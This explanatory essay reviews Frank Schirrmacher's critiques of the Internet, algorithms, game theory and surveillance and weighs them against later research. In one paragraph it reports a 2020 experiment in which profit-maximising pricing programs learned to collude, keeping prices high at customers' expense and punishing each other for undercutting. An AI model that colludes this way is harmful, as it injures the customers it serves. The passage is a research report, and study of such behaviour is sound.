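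Taylor's workers had a foreman, while many people check their mail at dinner without being ordered to, so the comparison is imperfect. The American technology writer Nicholas Carr, who agreed with most of the interview, suspected that people were turning into informavores because they wanted to. The comparison works better for employees whose managers expect an answer within minutes. Schirrmacher also saw Marxism returning in free information and in unpaid work on the Internet that mostly benefited Google. Unpaid work that enriches an owner does relate to Marx's ideas, but free newspaper articles have little to do with them.

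The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer of the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, whom Schirrmacher admired and often cited, described an influence in the other direction, with engineers modelling the computer on the way people already divided mental labour. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of mathematical tables like a factory, with a few mathematicians at the top and 70 or 80 unskilled people doing additions and subtractions at the bottom. Charles Babbage saw that a machine could replace the people at the bottom.

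Schirrmacher referred to "very recent studies" on the harm done by multitasking, probably including one that Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner of Stanford published in August 2009. They compared students who often used many media at once with students who rarely did, and found that the heavy multitaskers were worse at ignoring distractions and slower at switching between tasks. The groups were small, and distractibility may lead people to multitask rather than the reverse. In 2017 Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein repeated the tests and pooled the published results. The link between multitasking and distractibility almost disappeared once they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

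People lose time and make mistakes when they switch between two demanding tasks, an older finding that has held up well. John Bargh, a social psychologist at Yale, wrote on Edge that the brain does many things at once without our noticing, and that only conscious multitasking, such as talking on the phone while driving, goes badly. So Schirrmacher was right that multitasking is hard, but he had little reason to think it was damaging people's brains. He also wrote that the brain was changing physically, but this happens whenever anyone learns something.

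### Forgotten rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a good enough decision from little information. Gigerenzer had shown that such rules often do as well as elaborate calculation. Schirrmacher feared an "amputation of heuristics". People with calculators had stopped doing sums in their heads, and he expected them to lose many more rules of thumb as Google and other systems took over the work.

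Gigerenzer was calmer about computers changing human thought. He mentioned a bank accountant who had needed a calculator to work out 20 percent of 500 euros, but he gave this as the sort of example a technophobe would seize on. He noted that writing had made a trained memory less important, and that schools had largely replaced memorising with reading, but that writing had also let people compare texts and do higher arithmetic. He saw this as both a loss and a gain, and said that people had then adapted and built new tools.

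That is a fair answer for a society over centuries, but it is less comforting to someone who has to land an aeroplane when the autopilot fails. Schirrmacher titled one chapter "How We Unlearn the Art of Flying". In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put sixteen airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures, tasks that pilots stop practising when a computer does them.

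The evidence on memory is more mixed. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people were worse at remembering statements they expected a computer to save. Another experiment in the paper suggested that hard questions make people think of computers, but a team that repeated it for a large replication project in 2018 did not get the same result. People probably do remember less of something when they expect to look it up later, but they relied on notebooks in the same way before computers.

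### The concert and free will

Psychologists can measure memory, attention and skill, but Schirrmacher's claim about free will was of a different kind. He illustrated it with music recommendations. Apple's iTunes Genius already suggested music based on data about a listener's taste, and he expected later systems to predict whether he would like that night's concert. He said Google would be able to predict this from how people talked about the concert.

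He did not explain how this would work, but programmers already had a standard method. It uses the opinions of people who have heard the band on this tour, converted to marks out of five, and a record of what the listener has liked before. The program scores each person from 0 to 1 for how closely their taste matches the listener's, then averages their marks, giving more weight to people with similar taste. Suppose three people with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gave the concert 5, 4 and 1. The predicted mark is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) divided by 1.6, or about 4.4. The low mark has little effect because it comes from someone whose taste is quite different from the listener's.

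A listener who buys a ticket because of that number no longer judges for himself whether the evening is likely to be worth the money, but he can still find the concert boring. Schirrmacher worried more that the listener, knowing the number, would stop asking himself during the concert whether he liked what he heard. A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues gives this some support. They let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. When visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became even more popular, and different songs came out on top in different groups.

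None of this shows that people lack free will, since a good friend can also predict what someone will enjoy. McAfee compared the programs to the owner of a favourite record shop, except that they made fewer mistakes, and said she would gladly trade her free will for them. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defined free will as a brain system that pursues goals and responds to knowledge, without any immaterial soul. Such a system can be quite predictable and still make choices. On that definition, the concert program threatens free will only if people get out of the habit of choosing for themselves.

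Schirrmacher relied here on Bargh, and understood him to be claiming that free will did not exist. The question was already contentious in Germany, where the FAZ had printed a long dispute about it between neuroscientists and philosophers in 2003 and 2004. Bargh studied priming, in which a cue that people barely notice changes what they do next. In a reply more alarming than the interview, he wrote that psychologists were compiling an atlas of which cues produce which behaviour, and that artificial agents might one day search it and steer a person in real time. Carr took up the point in *The informavore in its cage*, a post on the blog Rough Type, and doubted that people could tell their own intentions from implanted ones. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, said that we were "bathing in primes".

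Later work has cast doubt on this part of the science. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated Bargh's most famous experiment, in which students who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor. They timed the walk with infrared sensors and found no effect. Kahneman warned priming researchers that year of a "train wreck" ahead, and in 2017 he admitted that he had trusted studies that were too small. Nobody has the atlas that Bargh described, but a company that wants to influence people doesn't need one, since it can show two versions of a message to a million users and keep the one that works. The worry about manipulation is therefore still justified, although the argument against free will has lost most of its support.

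Jaron Lanier thought that Schirrmacher had described the dominant digital ideology correctly but was repeating its mistake by treating the Internet as a power beyond human control. Lanier argued that people had made the Internet and supplied everything in it. He asked Schirrmacher to drop the tone of inevitability and said that the trend was worth resisting.

Schirrmacher did not reply in the discussion, but his foreword to the 2011 paperback reads like an answer. In the original edition he had written of the "authoritarian rule of the machines". In the foreword he called it fantasy that a computer would ever control people of its own accord, but said that the people, organisations and states behind the computers were well able to do so. He objected to bank clerks treating an algorithm's assessment of a borrower as final, but not to their using one. He added that doctors and bankers who overruled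 a computer were already at a legal disadvantage if things went wrong. This is a better argument than the one about free will, because it explains why a person with free will might still do what the program recommends.

### The way out

In the second half of the book, Schirrmacher argued that people could regain control of their thinking by leaving perfection to computers and allowing themselves to be imperfect. He wanted them to cultivate creativity, tolerance and presence of mind, which he said computers lacked. He gave more practical advice in the 2011 foreword. He wrote that schools should teach intuition and the tolerance of error, and that pupils should be free to search the Internet in their final exams, since anyone could look up the length of the Nile but it was harder to judge what was true and important. Pupils would still learn things by heart, but as exercise for the brain.

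Adam Soboczynski, who reviewed the book in Die Zeit on 19 November 2009, found its advice the least convincing part. According to the Russian version of his review in Zadorozhnaya (2010), *Наркотик под названием Интернет* ("A Drug Called the Internet"), he complained that the advice hardly went beyond exercising a "muscle" of self-control, with some meditation in the curriculum. He compared this to a homeopathic pill after so dark a diagnosis. He also saw a contradiction in expecting people crushed by algorithms to master the machine through insight and practice.

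Bloggers argued over the same point in December. In *Kommentarbaum zu Payback*, steppenhund (2009), a programmer who had worked with computers for forty years, wrote that he had rarely seen the things he met every day put together so densely. His host, Gregor Keuschnig, thought they were everyday complaints and that a publisher would have rejected the manuscript from an unknown author. He also called it naive to respond to an irreversible change with a plea for human error, while steppenhund considered this tension the book's strength. The contradiction is milder than the critics thought, because Schirrmacher wrote that people would be hopelessly inferior as long as they let the machines drive them, which leaves them free to stop.

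The remedy has worse problems. The idea of self-control as a muscle comes from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, who reported in 1998 that students who had resisted freshly baked cookies gave up sooner on a puzzle. When 23 laboratories tested the theory together in 2016 on more than 2,000 people, using a different task, they found almost no effect. Schirrmacher had also picked human strengths that he thought computers would never have, and he called one chapter "Computers Cannot Tell Stories". Steppenhund told Keuschnig in 2009 that it was a mistake to rest the case on creativity. He guessed that computers would need another sixty years to prove it, but language models were writing stories on request within fifteen years.

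Schirrmacher's proposal for newspapers has held up better. He said that Shakespeare and Kafka had translated their societies into literature, and that somebody now had to do the same for software. Newspapers reviewed books about technology but ignored the programs, which he saw as the texts that really shaped people's lives. He wanted sections that reviewed software, or at least its structures, though he knew that the main obstacle was the secrecy of Google's code. McAfee was alarmed at the idea of reading such reviews, and pointed out that she used a fridge every day without knowing how it worked. But software, unlike a fridge, can determine what she reads. In 2010 the FAZ gave a column called "From the Engine Room" to Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokeswoman for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, which came close to what he had asked for.

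### Pessimism and surrender

Schirrmacher insisted in the interview that "we are not talking about cultural pessimism". He argued that this technology dealt with thinking itself, and so conflicted with the European history of thought in a way that cars or television had not. Soboczynski thought these disclaimers were a rhetorical device to win over readers who expected a technophobe. He still saw Schirrmacher as the conservative of the earlier books, who preferred paper to screens.

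By coincidence, the writer Kathrin Passig published a list of the standard objections to new technology that December. Institute of Network Cultures' *internet and solutions for problems that no longer exist* (2009) summarised it, from "What the hell is it good for?" to the ninth objection, that the new thing weakens our ability to think, write and read, which is roughly the argument of the first half of "Payback". Pinker likewise recalled the panics over the telegraph, the typewriter and the postcard, though he exempted Schirrmacher from this criticism. He asked whether anyone would expect people to become cleverer if someone replaced Wikipedia with a shelf of volumes that cost thousands of dollars and never changed. This is a good test for sources of information, but it is less useful for judging skills, which people can lose even when the information improves.

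Schirrmacher was gloomier in private. After his death, the historian of science George Dyson quoted from their e-mails in Edge's *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014). In one, Schirrmacher asked whether people might adopt the signals and distractions of computers and begin to communicate with themselves as a computer communicates with them. He concluded, "Before the machines take over, man is surrendering." This is hard to reconcile with his denial of pessimism, but it fits the rest of his argument, in which people give something up long before any machine is intelligent enough to take it.

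German opinion of the book was divided. Andrian Kreye, who ran the rival feuilleton at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, wrote in November 2009 that it brought the digital debate up to date but did not advance it. In January 2010, *As the Network Forms Us*, an article on Brockman's website Edge, credited the book with giving depth to a German discussion that had been mostly about media and copyright. Both judgments can be true, because Schirrmacher's material was largely American and familiar to readers of Edge but new to many of his German readers.

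### When a machine does the work

Schirrmacher was writing about search engines and recommendation systems, which found and ranked items. The user still had to write the essay or make the diagnosis. Software can now do much of that work, so researchers can test more directly than he could his fear that people would lose skills.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published one such test in 2025, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. The pupils practised mathematics in three groups. One had only books and notes, one had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and one had a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with books, and those with the hints scored 127 percent higher. All the pupils then sat an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary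 chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the group with books, while those who had received hints did about as well as that group.

The experiment assigned the tools at random, so it is much stronger evidence than anything in "Payback". It supports Schirrmacher's claim that people fail to develop a skill when a machine does the work for them, but it also shows that the loss depends on how the software works. It counts against his plan for school exams, because if the pupils had been allowed to keep their chatbots in the exam, nobody would have noticed that they had learned less.

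Experienced people may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent a few months afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

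## Game theory, markets and surveillance in his last book and campaigns, 2011 to 2014

In 2002 Schirrmacher told the television interviewer Günter Gaus that he had always believed any way forward lay in the free play of forces. In August 2011 he wrote that he was beginning to think the left was right. Von Lucke criticises this reversal in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, but it took years and had an obvious cause, the financial crisis that came to a head in September 2008 when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

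### From Lehman Brothers to the left

In *What's Next?*, a FAZ editorial that October, Schirrmacher (2008) called greed the most innocuous explanation for what had happened. He wrote that Lehman's managers had known for months that their business would fail, but had carried on because they expected the collapse to hurt so many others that the government would have to step in. He took from the geographer Jared Diamond the idea that elites are more likely to ruin a society if they can shield themselves from the consequences. Millions of Germans, he argued, had been told for a decade to trust the markets and distrust the state, and now found they had based their most important decisions on speculation. He did not yet give the left any credit, and he did not want to leave the explaining to "left-wing demagogy".

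By 2009 Schirrmacher also suspected that computers had played a part in the financial crisis. "Isn't the financial crisis the first event where the machines have taken over?" he asked George Dyson in another of their e-mails on Edge. He had just had lunch with the German finance minister, who told him that for five days nobody could explain what was happening and that everything had depended on the computers.

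The answer to his question is probably no. The banks relied on computer models that badly underestimated the risk of American mortgages, but people made the loans and sold them on, and ministers and bankers decided which firms to rescue. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a better candidate. American share prices were briefly down about 9 percent for the day and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. In one 14-second period, high-speed trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, largely among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

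Schirrmacher's article of 14 August 2011 took its title from a column that Charles Moore, Margaret Thatcher's official biographer, had published in the Daily Telegraph three weeks before. Friedrich's *Krisenzeiten*, an essay for a Marxist journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Moore had complained that under globalisation banks now kept the profits of international success and spread the losses over the taxpayers of every nation. Schirrmacher agreed, and wondered whether he had been right as a conservative "a whole life long". According to Watching America's *Left-Wing Friends from the Right*, he called a decade of unrestrained financial markets the most successful rehabilitation programme ever for left-wing social criticism.

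The FAZ continued its campaign for months. It printed the sociologists Jens Beckert and Wolfgang Streeck on the debt crisis and, in December, the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht, who wanted to make the state independent of private capital markets. In November Schirrmacher praised a history of debt by the anarchist David Graeber as a "liberation". On 31 October the Greek prime minister, Giorgos Papandreou, had announced a referendum on the austerity terms of his country's rescue, to general outrage in the rest of Europe. Schirrmacher wrote that democracy was turning into junk, since people now let rating agencies and banking associations judge democratic decisions. In the blog post *Article*, Kofmel (2011) highlighted a passage in which Schirrmacher saw the moral conventions of the postwar period giving way to a supposedly higher economic rationality. Papandreou dropped the referendum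 within days of announcing it.

Friedrich didn't believe in the conversion. He pointed out that Schirrmacher's hero in the August article was Ludwig Erhard, the Christian Democrat who introduced the social market economy after the war, and concluded that Schirrmacher wanted to restore conservatism, not abandon it. Schirrmacher's later statements support this reading. When an interviewer asked him in 2013 whether the world needed a new capitalism, he said that Germany had already had one, the social market economy, and should have exported it. Schirrmacher had lost his faith in free financial markets, a smaller change than his headline suggested.

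### From the radar room to the stock exchange

In *Ego* (2013), Schirrmacher traced this economic rationality to the Cold War. He wrote that the crisis's social effects, not its economic ones, had prompted the book. The English translation, *Ego* (2015), accidentally reverses the meaning of that sentence.

The story opens in the 1950s with American soldiers who kept losing concentration as they watched radar screens for Soviet bombers. Scientists from the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force, photographed the screens and the crews' faces and then, in Schirrmacher's account, taught the men to think of the screen as a poker face. A moving dot might be an airliner or a bomber. The crews could not know what the Soviet Union was planning, so they were to assume that it cared only about winning and would bluff.

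Homo oeconomicus, the model person of economic theory, always chooses what best serves his own interest. Schirrmacher calls him "Number 2", a double of the real person. He had been a harmless textbook figure, but the first computers suited him well because they were bad at psychology and good at calculating the most profitable move. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supplied the formulas.

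When the Cold War ended, physicists and strategists who had lost their jobs took these methods to Wall Street. Hedge funds used them to guess what rival traders intended, and disguised their own orders to hide their intentions from rivals' programs. Schirrmacher argued that the same logic then spread to any system that infers what people want from what they click on, write and buy. His examples included Amazon's recommendations and Cataphora, a firm that searched employees' e-mails for their "true intentions".

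In the last step, people adapt by designing Facebook profiles for the personnel manager or the bank and treating their own lives as goods in a permanent auction. In an interview about the book, The Corner's *Angela Merkel is only buying time with her European policy*, Schirrmacher retold a story by the journalist Barbara Ehrenreich. She had attended a course based on "The Secret", a bestseller which promised that people could have anything if they wanted it enough. When she complained that it didn't work, the teacher asked whether she meant that it didn't work for her. Schirrmacher had already noticed the same self-blame in people who could not keep up with their screens, and here he gave it an economic cause.

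His numbers were again unreliable. The Corner introduces his case with the claim that investors now hold a share for 22 seconds on average, compared with four years in the past. An American trading day lasts six and a half hours, so every share would have to change hands about a thousand times a day. The actual average was a matter of months. Some trading programs do hold shares for seconds, but most shares are in funds and private accounts that trade far more slowly.

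### The prisoner's dilemma

Schirrmacher wrote that the new economy loved the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory. In the dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 1 year each | A gets 10 years, B goes free |
| **A confesses** | A goes free, B gets 10 years | 5 years each |

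If B stays silent, A gets one year by staying silent or none by confessing. If B confesses, A gets ten years by staying silent or five by confessing. Confessing is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both confess and get five years each, although they could have had one. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing only his own choice.

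Schirrmacher quoted a description of betrayal in this game as "the rationally sanctioned norm", but that conclusion assumes two players who care only about their own sentences and play once. Suppose that A counts each year of B's sentence as a fraction w of a year of his own. If B stays silent, A counts 1 + w years for staying silent and 10w for confessing, so he should stay silent if w is greater than one ninth. A little sympathy is therefore enough to change the answer if A trusts B to stay silent. If A expects B to confess, he will still confess himself unless he cares about B at least as much as about himself. Players who expect to meet again, with no known last round, can also have purely selfish reasons to cooperate, because each can punish a betrayal later.

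So game theory is a way to work out what follows from whatever the players want, not advice to be selfish. A few weeks after "Ego" came out, Ariel Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, wrote in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2013) that he doubted the theory could predict much at all. In his example, a ruler hides in one of four castles on a river, and an attacker can search only one. The second castle is golden and the others are white. If the ruler favoured any castle, a clever attacker would search it, so in theory the ruler chooses each with equal probability and is found 25 percent of the time. But when students played, about 40 percent on each side picked the third castle and 25 percent the golden one, and the attacker succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Rubinstein added that people who read about this result would play differently.

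He compared game theory to a collection of fables, which may help someone see a situation differently but can't forecast it. In nearly forty years he had not found a use for it in his daily life. The headline said game theory could save the euro and stop Iran's nuclear programme, but in the last paragraph he admitted he had made this up to attract readers.

The FAZ printed a short piece signed "schi.", evidently by Schirrmacher, beside Rubinstein's article. It described how Bank of America analysts had used game theory in 2012 to argue that Italy had the most to gain from leaving the euro. They expected an equilibrium in which Italy would refuse to reform and Germany would refuse to pay. Schirrmacher worried that such models could bring about what they describe, but Italy kept the euro. The game was between Italy and Germany and left out the European Central Bank, which promised in July 2012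 to do whatever it took to preserve the currency.

### Cooperation in experiments, and a history that is too neat

People cooperate in these games much more than selfish players would. In 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried out a version of the dilemma on two colleagues, who both cooperated in 60 of 100 rounds. Schlembach writes in a sympathetic obituary, *Wo endet das Leben eines Konservativen?*, that the strategists also tested their secretaries, who consistently cooperated. In 1995 David Sally pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that players cooperated a little under half the time. Schlembach complains that Schirrmacher barely mentions the research on how far people depart from the rational model.

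Schirrmacher could reply that he thought people were becoming selfish through contact with the model, not that they were selfish by nature. There is some evidence for this. In 1993 Robert Frank and colleagues reported that economics students betrayed their partner about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for other students, although selfish people may be more likely to study economics. In 2004 Varda Liberman and colleagues gave students the same dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated at first when it was called the Community Game, compared with about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game.

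If all of society had been trained to be selfish since the 1950s, however, cooperation should have declined. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) analyzed 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017 and found that cooperation between strangers had risen slightly. The studies used laboratory games, played mostly by students, but Schirrmacher built his argument on these games.

Schirrmacher's history is also too neat. "Ego" credits the economists around RAND with inventing game theory, but John von Neumann had proved its first major theorem in 1928 and published the founding book with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, before RAND existed. The radar experiments were mainly about teamwork, and the psychologists who ran them reported that crews coped with increasing simulated air traffic by learning to work together and ignore unimportant aircraft. The physicists who went to Wall Street mostly brought the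 mathematics of random movement, which they used to price options. Schirrmacher knew at least one of them, Emanuel Derman, who had worked at Goldman Sachs. He introduced Derman's new column in the FAZ, which began with the failure of models of the social world (Derman, 2012, *german models*).

Von Lucke found the plot spectacular but the thesis unoriginal, since the left had long criticised the triumph of homo oeconomicus. The British film-maker Adam Curtis had told much of the same story, including the part about the secretaries, in his 2007 television series "The Trap". Schlembach thought the book's worst omission was the people who operate the machinery, and could see why some critics found a conspiracy theory in it. By blaming a model for what banks and governments do, the book plays down the responsibility of bankers and ministers.

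### When a description becomes a rule

Some economists said that homo oeconomicus was only a simplification. Schirrmacher agreed that simplified models were not the problem, but he thought the problem began when engineers built them into systems that people have to use, because the models then "create the reality they model".

When traders use a financial model, market prices can move closer to its predictions, though the effect may not last. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for the price of share options. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed in 2003 that it fitted prices on the Chicago exchange poorly at first and very well a few years later, partly because traders carried sheets of prices calculated from it. After the crash of October 1987, it no longer fitted well.

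Schirrmacher's argument is strongest when applied to software, which is harder to ignore than those traders' sheets. Google auctions the advertising space beside its search results under rules that economists have analysed with game theory. A small shop that wants to appear there has to bid against its rivals, whether or not it thinks of business as a contest. In The Corner, Schirrmacher advised "do not play", which is hard for the shop to follow. When the interviewer asked what this would mean for Europe, he said that Europeans should decide for themselves what a cooperative continent and its young people were worth to them, and not leave that to the stock exchange.

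Schirrmacher was less reliable on what the machines would learn. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market, each programmed only to maximise its own profit. The programs in effect learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, keeping prices high at customers' expense and punishing each other for undercutting.

### Spyware, Snowden and Google

In 2009 Schirrmacher had asked for newspapers that would review software. On 9 October 2011 the FAZ's Sunday edition filled several pages with the code of a program that German police had secretly installed on suspects' computers. The Chaos Computer Club had obtained and analysed the program. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court had allowed the police to tap Internet calls in this way only if the software could do nothing else. The club found that this program could take screenshots and load further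 functions, including one to switch on the microphone. It also found that the program was so badly protected that outsiders could have taken control of it.

Bavaria's interior minister confirmed within days that his police had used the program. Few readers could understand the printed code, just as few could read the genome in 2000, but the code, unlike the genome, revealed something that the authorities had kept secret and that courts could act on. In 2017 parliament gave the police wider powers to use such software, and in 2025 the court struck down its use against offences that carry a maximum sentence of three years or less.

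In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how much of the world's communications the agency collected. In the feuilleton, Schirrmacher published writers who connected the spying with the companies that held the data. In July Evgeny Morozov argued that better laws and encryption would not be enough, because people were happily trading their data for free services. He wanted them to treat this as a political and moral question. Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, asked readers to be "the friction" and refuse to accept surveillance as inevitable. In December the FAZ was one of about thirty newspapers that printed an appeal in which more than 500 writers called on the United Nations to adopt a bill of digital rights.

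Martin Schulz, the Social Democrat president of the European Parliament, joined the debate on 6 February 2014. He warned of a "technological totalitarianism" and called for a social movement to tame digital capitalism as the labour movement had once tamed industrial capitalism. In April the FAZ printed an article by Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and then an open letter to him from Mathias Döpfner, the head of Axel Springer, which publishes Bild. Döpfner wrote that his company was afraid of Google. A Springer subsidiary had once lost 70 percent of its traffic within days because of a change to the search algorithm. He wanted Google to disclose how it ranked results and to stop favouring its own services, and suggested that it limit its power voluntarily before politicians broke it up. In May Sigmar Gabriel, the economics minister, described breaking up Google as a last resort.

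Döpfner's complaint was well founded, but he also competed with Google for advertising money, and German publishers, including the FAZ, had an interest in making Google pay for excerpts from their articles. The movement that Schulz called for never appeared, but the European Commission later agreed with Döpfner on the main point. In 2017 it fined Google 2.4 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service, and the European Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

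### After his death

Schirrmacher died of a heart attack in Frankfurt on 12 June 2014, aged 54. The Irish Times reported that Gabriel, whose article on Google had appeared four weeks earlier, told the press he had lost a friend. Schlembach noticed that the FAZ had taken Schirrmacher's name off its masthead by the next day.

That summer von Lucke advised anyone who thought Schirrmacher's fears exaggerated to look at Facebook, which, he wrote, had successfully changed the emotions of hundreds of thousands of users. In January 2012 Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. For some users, the program left out some of their friends' posts containing positive words, and for others some of those containing negative words. Control groups lost posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves, but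 the difference was about one word in a thousand. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The study also measured words rather than moods, so von Lucke overstated the result. Still, Facebook's ability to run such an experiment on so many people without asking them supports Schirrmacher's fears.

Zuboff took the argument furthest. In September 2014 she described "surveillance capitalism" in the FAZ, and later developed the idea into a long book, published in German in 2018 and in English in 2019. It argues that companies predict people's behaviour from their data, sell the predictions and then try to steer people's behaviour so that the predictions come true. This is close to the central claim of "Ego", but Zuboff's book has much better evidence and leaves out the radar crews.

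Jakob Augstein held a symposium in Schirrmacher's memory and turned it into a book, "Reclaim Autonomy", with a foreword by Schulz and contributions from Zuboff, Morozov and Constanze Kurz. In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, a review for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Kreye (2018) called the project honourable, particularly because so little of Schirrmacher's spirit was left in the FAZ's feuilleton. But he thought any attempt to claim Schirrmacher's legacy was futile. Schirrmacher had written in the pioneering days, when one could see the technology as utopian or dystopian, and he had seen it both ways. Kreye wrote that by 2018 digital conferences were dealing with "a brutal present".
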